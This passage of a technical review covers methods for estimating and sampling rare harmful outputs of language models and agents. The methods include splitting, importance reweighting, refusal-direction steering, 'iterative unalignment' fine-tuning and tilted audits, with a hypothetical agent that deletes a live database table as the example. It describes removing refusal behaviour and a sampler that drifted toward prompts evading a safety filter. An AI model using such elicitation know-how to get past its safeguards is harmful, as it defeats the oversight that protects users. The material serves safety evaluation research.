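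The estimate is right on average for any grouping, but it varies less when the groups better separate texts with different chances of ending in harm. Liu and colleagues tested several groupings on a 33-million-parameter story model, using a prompt that produced about 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. They repeated each estimate 40 times, using 14,336 stories each time. An efficiency of 2 means ordinary sampling would need twice as many stories for the same accuracy.

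| Basis for the groups | Final stories that were toxic | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score throughout | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal state early on, toxicity score later (best version) | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.18 |

Choosing which texts to copy by toxicity score alone made nearly every final story toxic, but the estimate was less accurate than one from ordinary sampling. The first few words of a story seldom show whether it will turn toxic, so early scores are a poor guide. The model's internal state (the numbers it computes as it reads the text so far) is a better early predictor. Still, the best version only halved the number of stories needed.

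Two other methods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method, seem to have done worse than ordinary sampling on this prompt. The spread of their estimates corresponds to efficiencies of about 0.5 and 0.6. These figures are rough because a few very large estimates can dominate the spread across 40 repetitions. The true rate is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 28%, because it was estimated from about a million ordinary stories, of which only about 13 were toxic.

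Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful requests. Between ordinary sampling and the best version of Weighted Ensemble, the share of harmful replies rose from 2.6% to 2.9% for disinformation, fell from 3.8% to 2.3% for hate and harassment, and rose from 0.25% to 0.6% for illegal goods. The splitting therefore did little to concentrate the samples on harm, although its probability estimates were closer to the reference than those of the competing methods.

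Weighted Ensemble samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The reused samples gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate when the early groups were based on the model's internal state. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which was set up to sample only the original event, gave an estimate 61% too low.

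### Splitting over prompts

Harm can also depend on the input, in which case a tester can split a population of prompts in the same way as a population of runs. Starting from a stated distribution of prompts, this gives a distribution over the prompts that lead to harm.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used this approach on models with one, two or four layers. The models were given random strings of tokens and always output the most likely next token. The paper estimated how often that output would be a particular token. A natural graded score for this event is how far the model's score for that token falls short of its highest score for any other token. This gap narrows gradually as the event gets closer, even while the model still outputs a different token.

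Words can't change by small amounts, so the researchers varied the model's internal activations near its last layer. They tested 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and compared the estimates with results from about 4 billion random inputs. Methods that searched over the text often found nothing and gave estimates of zero. The splitting method avoided most of these failures, and it beat the best earlier method on all three models on a measure that treats over- and underestimates alike. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it did better when the measure penalized underestimates heavily.

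Such samples are less helpful for seeing what a typical failure looks like. Some of the activations may not correspond to any text. Their proportions also depend on an assumed bell-like distribution with heavy tails. Parulekar and Liu fitted this distribution to ordinary activations, but it didn't always match them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method for models that outsiders can only query. It draws a list of 200 random numbers and converts it into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small open model. The conversion is fixed, so changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt. RARETRAP sends the prompt to the model under test and scores the reply by its length or repetitiveness. The splitting follows the five-level example, with 1,000 prompts per level and the top 100 as parents.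 If at least 20 of the first 200 replies already meet the target, RARETRAP stops there.

The table shows how often some of the models wrote at least 20,000 tokens. All four received prompts from the same distribution.

| Model | Estimated probability | Replies used | Length thresholds (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 1,900 | 3,706 → 20,000 |
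| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 | 330 → 562 → 20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00034 | 3,700 | 878 → 1,719 → 8,118 → 20,000 |

Length works well as a score because prompts that produce fairly long replies are related to prompts that produce endless ones. Once Qwen3-14B's replies to the population of prompts had passed 562 tokens, about 39% of them ran on to 20,000. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have seen no answer. With Claude, a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% of those at the fourth level, so the sampler was partly selecting for prompts that got past the filter.

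In four settings where Eshra and colleagues could compare RARETRAP with ordinary sampling, its average estimates fell within the margin of error. They don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events. The probabilities also describe an artificial population of prompts, and some estimates changed by a factor of almost 60 when they built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary.

### Harms that are all or nothing

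Unlike readability, length and repetition, many of the harms that matter for agents either happen or don't, such as deleting the live table. If the only score is the judge's verdict, all 1,000 runs in the first population will probably tie at zero, leaving no top 100 to copy. Splitting is then no better than ordinary sampling.

The prefix harm probability would be the ideal score, but Yang and colleagues point out that learning it from ordinary runs is itself a rare-event problem, because hardly any of them end in harm. A common alternative is to borrow a score, such as a toxicity classifier's, although the Weighted Ensemble results show that this can mislead early on. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead learned scores from labelled examples. They studied conversations of up to 20 turns in which an attacking model tried to get harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A score that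 had worked well on images of handwritten digits gave an average error of 56.6% on these conversations. Another score reduced it to 2.6%, well inside the uncertainty of the reference values. When the researchers applied that second score to another type of attack without recalibrating it, the error rose to about 42%.

That study had plenty of labelled failures because the attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of conversations. The event became rare only when the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers, such as one user in 1,000. If an agent causes harm once in 100,000 runs, a tester would have almost no examples to learn a score from or to check it against.

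A bad score may still lead to harmful runs, but of the wrong kinds. Suppose a tester thinks the disk-space agent is dangerous because it is careless, and gives a run one point for skipping the runbook, two for deleting the live table by either route, and three for harm. Out of 1,000 runs, about 20 skip the runbook and pass the first level. A run that reads the runbook can pass only by deleting the table, and 91% of the time none of the 1,000 does, so the whole population descends from careless runs. Later cuts could bring back a run that reads the runbook, but it would survive only if it also deleted the table, which happens once in 10,000 tries.

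In 91% of cases, the tester would conclude that all the harmful runs skip the runbook, when the true figure is 67%, and would put the base rate at about 10 in a million instead of 14.9. In the other 9%, a careful run that deletes the table gets through and is copied. Careful runs then make up around five-sixths of the deletions, and the estimated base rate is about 60 in a million. The average over many attempts is correct, but a tester who tries it once will get badly wrong results.

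A safer choice is to score something that must happen before the harm can occur. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. A score for the command alone also favors attempts that lack the permissions, which wastes some samples but doesn't exclude any harmful runs. Yang and colleagues argue that a score that misses some harmful runs is worse than one that is too broad, because the sampler may never find those runs.

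For the disk-space agent, deleting the live table is such a condition. Making it a level keeps both kinds of accident in their correct proportions. But it leaves a large gap, since only about one run in 3,400 gets that far and the rest all get the same score. A tester could fill the gap by rewarding smaller steps, such as listing the tables, but each extra step adds another guess about how accidents happen.

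Even a good score may not be enough if the sampler can't move between distant texts. Yang and colleagues tried the Nottingham group's score-guided chains on events whose probabilities they had verified independently, using short texts from small models. The chains worked for moderately rare events but got no hits on those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They blame the small changes the chains make, which seldom lead to an isolated group of harmful texts. They were promoting a rival method, iterative unalignment, but that method did succeed on events of this kind with the help of a graded signal. The same kind of chain got much further with readability, perhaps because a story can become harder to read one syllable at a time.

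## Sampling from a less safe version of the model and reweighting

A tester who can change a model's internals can alter the model so that harm becomes common, then use importance weights to correct for the alteration. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied importance sampling to the random inputs of small models to estimate how often they would output a particular token. The methods in this section instead mostly keep the input fixed and change how the model replies. The evidence comes from single replies, texts of up to 50 tokens and three-turn conversations, not from agents that act on an environment.

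### From altered runs to the harm posterior

Suppose someone alters the disk-space agent so that it behaves much more recklessly:

| | Original agent | Altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the runbook | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Deletes the live table after skipping | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Deletes the live table after reading | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Rate of harm | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 44 |

A harmful run that skipped the runbook has an importance weight of (0.02 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.00044. One that read the runbook has a weight of (0.98 × 0.0001)/(0.1 × 0.001), or 0.98. A million runs of the altered agent would give, on average:

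| | Harmful runs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the runbook | 22,500 | 0.00044 | 10 |
| Read the runbook | 5 | 0.98 | 4.9 |

Dividing the total weight, 14.9, by a million runs gives the correct base rate. To recover the harm posterior, divide each harmful run's weight by the total weight of all the harmful runs:

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

These self-normalized weights add up to one. The runs that skipped the runbook have 10/14.9 of the total, the same 67% as before. Someone who wants to read typical accidents can draw harmful runs at random in proportion to their weights. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the tester doesn't need to know the base rate. Like other ratios of estimates, the shares are slightly biased in small samples.

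The effective sample size shows how much information the weighted runs contain:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and falls to nearly one when a single run has almost all the weight. The 22,505 harmful runs in the table have an effective sample size of only about 46, because five of them have a third of the total weight.

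Yang and colleagues split the error of a base-rate estimate into two parts. Let $r$ be the proposal's rate of harm and $N$ the number of runs. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{estimate})}{p(S)^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(p_S \,\|\, q_S)}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the harm posterior and the proposal's own harmful runs. The left-hand term in the brackets is large when the proposal seldom causes harm, and the right-hand term is large when it causes harm in the wrong proportions. For the altered agent they come to about 43 and 21,600. Ordinary sampling has only the left-hand term, which is about 67,000. The altered agent causes harm 1,500 times as often as the original, but it reduces the number of runs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of only three.

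Both terms are zero only for the ideal proposal, the harm posterior. A sampler that is good at producing typical accidents is therefore also good for estimating their rate. Xun and colleagues also found in practice that samplers closer to the harm posterior gave more accurate estimates of the base rate.

### Activation steering

Angell and colleagues build their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) along a direction linked to some behavior. For harmful requests, they use a direction $d$ linked to refusal, found by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then remove part of each activation vector $v$ that lies along it:

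$$v \leftarrow v - \lambda \,(d \cdot v)\, d$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes harmful replies more common, but it also takes the steered model further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. The researchers therefore bring the steered model $u$ back towards the original in two ways. One is to mix the two models' probabilities for each token:

$$q(\text{token}) = (1-\alpha)\,u(\text{token}) + \alpha\,p(\text{token})$$

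The mixture gives every token at least $\alpha$ times its original probability, so no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the limit is 2 per token, which still allows a weight of $10^{15}$ after 50 tokens. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole reply would keep the weight of the whole reply to at most 2. But if the steered model never produced some kind of harm, that kind would appear only half as often as in ordinary sampling.

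The other way is to let the steered model write the beginning of the reply and the original model finish it. The tokens after the switch have the same probability under both, so they don't affect the weight. This suits harmful requests, where the opening words often determine whether the model refuses, but an agent may make its decisive mistake much later. If the original model took over from the altered disk-space agent right after the decision about the runbook, harm would occur about once in 2,200 runs instead of once in 44.

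Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by minimizing the forward KL divergence from the harm posterior to the proposal. They can't sample from the harm posterior, so they generate replies with randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones and reweight them. They tune on a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for every request. The tuning can penalize a proposal for missing a kind of harm only if that kind appears in the tuning replies.

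The main test used the 313 harmful requests from the researchers' repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 steered replies with a reference from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most estimates closely matched the reference, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Another test used leading questions that might draw flattery or invented facts. There, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behavior.

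The reference is weak for requests that rarely get a harmful reply. If a request gets one once in 10,000 tries on average, 10,000 ordinary replies have a 37% chance of containing none, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a reference of zero from the comparison. Some of their estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, are far too small to check against the reference. The method also did poorly on Liu and colleagues' story prompt, which is another reason for caution with rarer events.

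### Iterative unalignment

Steering moves a model along one direction and needs examples of the behavior to find it. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model, changing its weights (its learned parameters, not the importance weights), and don't need a single harmful example to start. Their method, iterative unalignment, repeatedly generates a batch of texts from the current copy and adjusts the copy to increase

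$$\text{average of}\;\big[\,G(\text{text}) - \lambda\, D(\text{text})\,\big].$$

The guide $G$ is a graded signal that should rise as the event becomes more likely. The penalty $D$ is the reverse KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the original's, summed over every position in the text. It therefore compares the models on every possible next token, and gives feedback even when the batch contains no harmful text.

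Using reverse KL as the penalty is a compromise. The chi-squared divergence determines the error, but its largest contributions come from texts that the copy hardly ever writes, so a batch usually misses them. Reverse KL is easier to measure because it depends mainly on texts the copy writes often. It discourages the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event, but it can't bring back a way that the copy has stopped using because of the guide.

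The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, also has to change during training, because the copy collapses onto a few texts if $\lambda$ is too low and the event stays rare if it is too high. The method raises $\lambda$ when the effective sample size is below a target, which pulls the copy back towards the original, and lowers $\lambda$ when the effective sample size is above the target. Until a tenth of the batch shows the event, the target is 0.5% of the whole batch. After that, it is 10% of the texts that show the event, so for 1,000 harmful texts the target is an effective sample size of 100.

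Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion. Most were as simple as whether a particular token appeared in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The rarest events can't practically be checked by counting how often they occur. For single tokens, however, a reference value can be calculated from the probability the model gives the token at each position in ordinary texts, so every text contributes even if the token never appears in it. About a million texts were enough to estimate the reference value for even the rarest event to within roughly 1%.

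For single-token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute for training. For events in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples after training, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Training took another 38,400 texts per event.

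Events that required three tokens were harder. Counting the compute used for training, the largest gain was 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in order. It was only 11-fold when they could appear in any order, because the copy then had to cover every order. For the most common of these events, training took far more compute than it saved.

In these comparisons, an estimate counted as good enough if it was within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. That accuracy is enough to be useful for a rate of 1 in 100 million, but not for finding out what typical harm looks like. If the rates of the disk-space agent's two kinds of accident could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated share of accidents in which the agent skipped the runbook could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%.

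The guide was also unusually good because, for single tokens, it was the average log-probability of the target token itself. A tester who is worried that an agent will delete a table has no such direct signal.

### Good-looking weights and a missing route

A proposal undercovers a kind of harm if it hardly ever produces it. As with the hurried agent, a batch may show no sign of the problem. Suppose a tester runs the altered disk-space agent until it has caused harm 1,000 times, which takes about 44,000 runs. In 80% of such batches, the agent skips the runbook in every harmful run. All 1,000 harmful runs then have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible. The tester would report a base rate of 10 in a million, with a standard error of 0.3, and conclude that every accident begins with a skipped runbook. The true base rate is 14.9 in a million, and only 67%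 of accidents begin that way.

In another 18% of batches, the agent read the runbook in exactly one harmful run. That run has more than twice the weight of the other 999 combined, so the effective sample size drops to 2.1 and the estimated base rate jumps to 32 in a million. A tester who discarded the run as an outlier would lose the only evidence of a third of the accidents.

Yang and colleagues point out that effective sample size can stay high no matter how badly a proposal undersamples routes that are missing from the batch. They use it to tune training, not to certify the result. In a small test, they trained a copy of the model to produce the token "connect" and then used it to estimate the probability of events that other tokens could also satisfy. The errors grew as they added alternative tokens, because the copy hadn't been trained to produce them.

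A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one isn't much reassurance. A better check is to take a harmful run that the original agent really produced, perhaps from an incident in use, and calculate its weight. The tester only needs the probability the proposal gives each token in that run, so the proposal doesn't have to generate it. If the record of a real accident showed the agent reading the runbook, its weight would be about 2,200 times that of the accidents in the tester's batch, which would expose the gap. One such record can reveal a missing route but can't rule out others.

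Using proposals that fail in different ways also helps. An agent altered to ignore instructions and one altered to misread file listings might cause different accidents, and a mixture of the two could cover both. The weights remain correct if the tester divides by the run's probability under the whole mixture, not just under the version that produced it.

### Blending two models and extrapolating

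A different approach avoids importance weights by measuring how fast harm becomes rarer as a less safe model turns into the original. It blends the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For a less safe model $u$ and a number $\alpha$ between zero and one, the blended model chooses each token with probability

$$p_\alpha(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})^{\alpha}\, u(\text{token})^{1-\alpha}.$$

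At $\alpha = 0$ this is the less safe model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original. The tester measures the rate of harm at several values of $\alpha$ where harm is still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to distinguish harmful requests the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. It also beat importance sampling, although the proposal in that comparison was the fully altered model, without the tuning and mixing that Angell and colleagues use. Distinguishing the two groups requires only ranking the requests correctly, so the 30-fold saving is weak evidence that each estimated rate is accurate. The straight line is also an empirical pattern that may not hold for other models or behaviors.

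Critics object that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose an agent deletes a table once in 100,000 runs and leaks a password once in a million, but the only harm its less safe version causes is leaking passwords. As the tester blends in the less safe version, only leaks become more common. The fitted line follows the leaks and gives an estimate of one in a million, but the true rate of harm is 11 in a million. Importance sampling with the same less safe model would miss the deletions too.

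Extrapolation also gives only the rate of harm. The harmful runs collected for it come from the blended models, and the proportions of different kinds of harmful run can be misleading even when the blend is close to the original. If the tester blends the original disk-space agent with the reckless one, 99% of deletions at the halfway point follow a skipped runbook. Three-quarters of the way to the original, the share is still 94%. It falls to 67% only at the original itself, where deletions are rare again.

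### Tilted decoding in multi-turn audits

In an automated audit, one language model plays the user, converses with the model under test and scores the result. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, combined such audits with a tilt towards a chosen behavior. At each token, the tested model computes its ordinary probabilities and a second set, conditioned on a description that encourages the behavior. The sampler then chooses tokens with probability proportional to

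$$p(\text{token}) \times p_{\text{prompted}}(\text{token})^{\beta}.$$

This resembles the exact rule for sampling harmful runs, except that it uses the prompted model's probability in place of the token's effect on the chance of harm. It requires no training, but the prompted model's probability is only a guess about which tokens lead to the behavior.

The researchers tested four open models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviors, with 100 three-turn scenarios per behavior. Their full method also lets the auditing model revise its messages between attempts. They compared it with taking the highest-scoring of eight ordinary attempts per scenario, which used the same amount of computing time. The full method scored higher in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score was 100% with the full method and 51% with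 ordinary attempts. These percentages measure how strongly a judge thought the behavior was present in the conversations, not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary replies they had to sample before the best one matched a single tilted reply to the same message. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations, with a median of about 49. But the ordinary replies that matched were different from the ones tilting produced, and the tilted sampler was no more likely to write them than to write an earlier ordinary reply. Tilting had made some examples of the behavior much more common, but not others.

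This is the main danger in using an altered model for diagnosis. Without weights, its harmful runs show how the altered model fails. An investigator can use them to prove that a failure is possible, and they may be useful for training a monitor, but how often each kind of failure appears depends on the alteration. Someone who read only the altered disk-space agent's accidents might conclude that enforcing the runbook would prevent all harm, when at least a third of the original agent's accidents would still happen.

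The danger remains even when the text looks natural. In the self-harm test, the original model gave tokens a geometric average probability of about 27% in its ordinary replies and 40% in replies from the full method. The elicited replies were therefore plausible, but more predictable word by word than the model's usual ones. A typical reply contains some unlikely words, just as 100 tosses of a coin biased towards heads usually include some tails.

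The tilt favors choices that are already likely. If the original and prompted models each have a 2% chance of skipping the runbook, there is no reason to change the odds. But with $\beta = 1$ the formula squares the probabilities of skipping and not skipping before rescaling them, which cuts the chance of skipping to 0.04%.

Reweighting would be difficult here. The method forbids tokens whose probability under the original model is too low, and reweighting can't recover runs that the sampler can't produce. If the same rule applied to the disk-space agent's actions, with a minimum probability of 0.001, an agent that had read the runbook could never delete the table. The method also makes several attempts at a conversation for each scenario and keeps one, based partly on its score, so the formula for choosing tokens no longer gives the probability that a conversation ends up in the sample.

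### Why long runs are the hard case

The weights vary more as runs get longer, and a simple model shows how fast. Suppose that each token's log-weight varies independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Over $T$ tokens, the variance of the total log-weight is $T\sigma^2$. If the total roughly follows a bell curve, the fraction of the sample that remains effective is

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-T\sigma^2}.$$

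With $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical token is only about 10% more or less likely under one model than under the other. The effect on the sample is:

| Tokens written by the agent | Fraction of the sample that remains effective |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion |

Yang and colleagues tested iterative unalignment on texts of at most 50 tokens. An agent can easily write 2,000. At that length, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, it would take about 500 million runs to get as much information as one exact sample gives. To keep 61% of the sample effective, the standard deviation per token would have to fall to about 0.016.

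A tester would not see the full extent of this collapse, because the effective sample size computed from a batch is never less than one. With 1,000 runs, the measured fraction can't fall below 0.1%, even when the true fraction is 2 in a billion. The few runs with the largest weights would make up nearly the whole estimate, and these runs would differ from batch to batch.

Much of the variation in the weights may have nothing to do with harm. If the altered model is more likely to write "I'll check the disk" than "Let me check the disk", the weights change, even though the investigator only wants to know whether the agent skipped the runbook. Comparing the decision's probability under the two models would remove this noise, but that requires summing the probabilities of every way of wording the decision, which is rarely possible.

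More of the sample may remain effective in real runs than the table suggests, because two versions of a model could agree almost perfectly on most tokens and differ at a few decisions. If they differed at only 50 tokens out of 2,000, 61% of the sample would remain effective. A tester could arrange this by using the altered model only at chosen points and the original everywhere else. But the tester has to choose those points, and an accident that begins at any other decision would be as rare as before.

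Another option is to limit how far the altered model can push a run from normal behavior in total. For each chosen token, the sampler divides its probability under the altered model by its probability under the original. It multiplies these ratios together as the run proceeds, and switches to the original model once the product reaches a limit. The limit can't be small, because raising the rate of harm from 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 100 requires making at least some harmful runs about 670 times as likely.

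If the environment can be copied, resampling during the run also helps, because it discards low-weight runs early. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending their method to conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user's probabilities cancel out of the weights, as an environment's do. They left the formula untested because of the compute required.

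## How close the samples come to the true distribution

A sampler is faithful if its harmful runs have the same distribution as the original agent's harmful runs. Faithfulness is separate from the hit rate, which is the share of the sampler's runs that end in harm, and from the compute each run takes. Rejection sampling is perfectly faithful but takes a great deal of compute. The altered disk-space agent takes little, since it causes harm once in 44 runs, but it hardly ever causes the kind of accident that makes up a third of the original agent's accidents.

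The forward and reverse KL divergences both measure faithfulness, and each can miss a fault that the other catches:

| The sampler's harmful runs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 99% skip the runbook (the hurried agent) | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| All skip the runbook | infinite | 0.40 |
| Half are true samples, and half are one bizarre accident that makes up a billionth of the real ones | 0.69 | 9.7 |

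An agent that always skips the runbook looks nearly as good as the hurried agent if we measure only reverse KL. If we measure only forward KL, the sampler that produces a bizarre accident in half its runs looks like the best of the three.

### Faithfulness and sample size

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an identity that connects faithfulness to the hit rate. If $q$ is the sampler's distribution over all its runs, $q_S$ its distribution over harmful runs and $q(S)$ its hit rate, then

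$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S) + \log \frac{1}{q(S)}.$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate is about the exponential of the left-hand side. Estimating the base rate therefore takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_S \| q_S)}/q(S)$ runs.

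The rule can give far too few runs when there are two very different kinds of accident. The altered disk-space agent has a forward KL of 2.13 and a hit rate of 1 in 44, so the rule gives about 375 runs. Those runs would contain about eight accidents, but almost certainly none in which the agent read the runbook, because that happens once in 200,000 runs.

Beh and colleagues prove a stricter condition. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges if and only if the ratio $p_S/q$ for a typical true accident becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. This ratio is about 30 for accidents after the agent skipped the runbook and about 66,000 for accidents after the agent read it, so the number of samples has to be much larger than 66,000. KL averages the logarithms of the two ratios, so it doesn't show how large the second one is.

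### The PosteriorBench test

Few researchers have measured forward KL, because doing so requires samples from the true distribution. Most have judged their samplers by easier measures, such as the error in an estimated probability. Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to compare methods against a large set of true samples.

The experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run a billion times. The model generated 50 million replies, each at most 50 tokens long, to each of 20 short opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Simple text-matching rules checked every reply for seven behaviors: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a swear word, a mention of a goblin, a word repeated three times in a row, and a phrase of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Each stands in for a broader kind of unwanted behavior, though none is harmful in the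 way that deleting a database is. Labelling with these rules is exact and takes little compute.

Of the 140 combinations of message and behavior, 108 produced at least 500 hits (replies that showed the behavior). For each behavior, the researchers chose the rarest, median and most common combinations, which gave 21 tasks with base rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They held back 250 true hits per task for scoring.

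A method takes the model and the yes-or-no rule and must build a sampler. The researchers measure the compute used to build it in inferences, where generating a reply, computing its probability and taking a training step on it each count as one. The finished sampler must have a hit rate of at least 10% and use no more than two inferences per reply. If its hit rate is lower, the method gets the score of a sampler that always gives the same reply.

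Because forward KL can be infinite, the researchers cap each reply's contribution at 50. With that cap, the disk-space agent that always skips the runbook would score about 16. A sampler that covers every route but gives each true run far too little probability could get the same score. Setting the cap anywhere from 10 to 200 didn't change the main comparisons.

### The methods

Xun and colleagues compared methods that train a model with methods that only change its prompt or activations. The training methods were:

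- Plain fine-tuning collects true hits by rejection sampling and trains a copy of the model to imitate them.
- GFlowNet fine-tuning trains a model on its own samples until it produces each output with probability proportional to a reward, which here is the original model's probability for a hit and almost nothing for a miss.
- Contrastive twist learning is the method from Zhao and colleagues, here without resampling.
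- Distributional policy gradient trains a model on its own samples to minimize a chosen divergence from the target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended it from forward KL to other divergences.
- Distributional control, from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), trains on weighted samples from a saved copy of the model, and updates the saved copy whenever the trained model gets closer to the target.

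GFlowNets are the most direct attempt to sample outputs in the right proportions. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by asking a 6-billion-parameter model for a random whole number up to 100. The model gave some numbers much more often than others. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to give valid numbers but didn't correct the imbalance, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

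The methods without training were activation steering, a fixed instruction that asked for the behavior, and prompt selection. In prompt selection, another language model writes many candidate system prompts, and the researchers choose one by its score. They also tried mixtures, which pick a prompt at random for each reply from up to 16 of the best.

### The results

No method got close to the true distribution with few inferences. The training-free methods stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, while their KL divergences were still high. Plain fine-tuning kept improving and caught up with them after about a million inferences. None of the more elaborate training methods was more efficient than plain fine-tuning, except that GFlowNet's reverse KL was lower at the largest budget, by less than one standard error.

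The table shows the training methods at about 500,000 inferences, with three attempts at each of the 21 tasks.

| Method | Failed attempts (of 63) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Contrastive twist learning | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| Distributional control | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
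| Distributional policy gradient (forward KL) | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

GFlowNet had by far the highest hit rate, so a tester who looked only at hit rates would have picked the wrong method. A forward KL of 10 means that the sampler gives replies from the true distribution about 1/22,000 of their correct probability, on geometric average. In a 50-token reply, the error reaches that size if each token gets only about 18% less probability than it should.

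The elaborate methods mostly failed on the rarest tasks. They learn from hits found during training, and on eight of the tasks the original model produces fewer than one hit in 10,000 replies. Several of these methods had done well in earlier tests that supplied a graded score, but Xun and colleagues gave only yes-or-no labels because an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. Go and colleagues had found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL, often worked much better than forward KL, but on PosteriorBench the Jensen–Shannon version failed to reach the 10% hit rate in more than half of its attempts.

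Lowering the required hit rate to 1% made few of the failed attempts succeed, but it cut plain fine-tuning's forward KL from 10.0 to 4.6 and its reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4. Longer training raises the hit rate but makes the samples less faithful to the true distribution, so a tester who can discard 99 of every 100 replies can train for less time and get more typical hits.

Plain fine-tuning needs true hits to train on, and at a budget of a million inferences it had a median of 304. An investigator who only wants to know what typical hits are like could read those 304 and skip the training, because they are exact samples. They would give the share of hits with any given feature to within about three percentage points (one standard error). A sampler that replays the stored hits gets the worst possible forward KL on the benchmark, because none of the held-back replies is among them. The benchmark's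 scores therefore measure how well a method generates new samples and assigns them probabilities, an ability that is necessary for importance weights but not always for diagnosis.

Across 4,968 samplers that met the hit-rate requirement, the size of the error in the estimated base rate had a rank correlation of 0.90 with forward KL and 0.85 with reverse KL. With 960 samples, the best prompt methods' estimates were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. Plain fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four. Samplers with fewer samples than Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule requires mostly underestimated the base rate.

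### What the samples look like

One message in the benchmark asks what "get sandbagged" means, and a reply counts as a hit if it contains a particular swear word. The original model's true hits read like dictionary entries that happen to include the word, often as a rough synonym. Plain fine-tuning produced similar entries, with a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3 on this task. The best selected prompt produced replies that insulted the user, with both KLs at about 25. Steering produced strings of broken words mixed with swearing, with a forward KL of 50.0 and a reverse KL of 47.3.

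In the true samples, the model swears while calmly explaining slang. Someone who had only the prompted replies would think that it swears when it becomes hostile. A developer relying on those replies might train the model to stay polite, which might do little to stop it from swearing when it defines slang.

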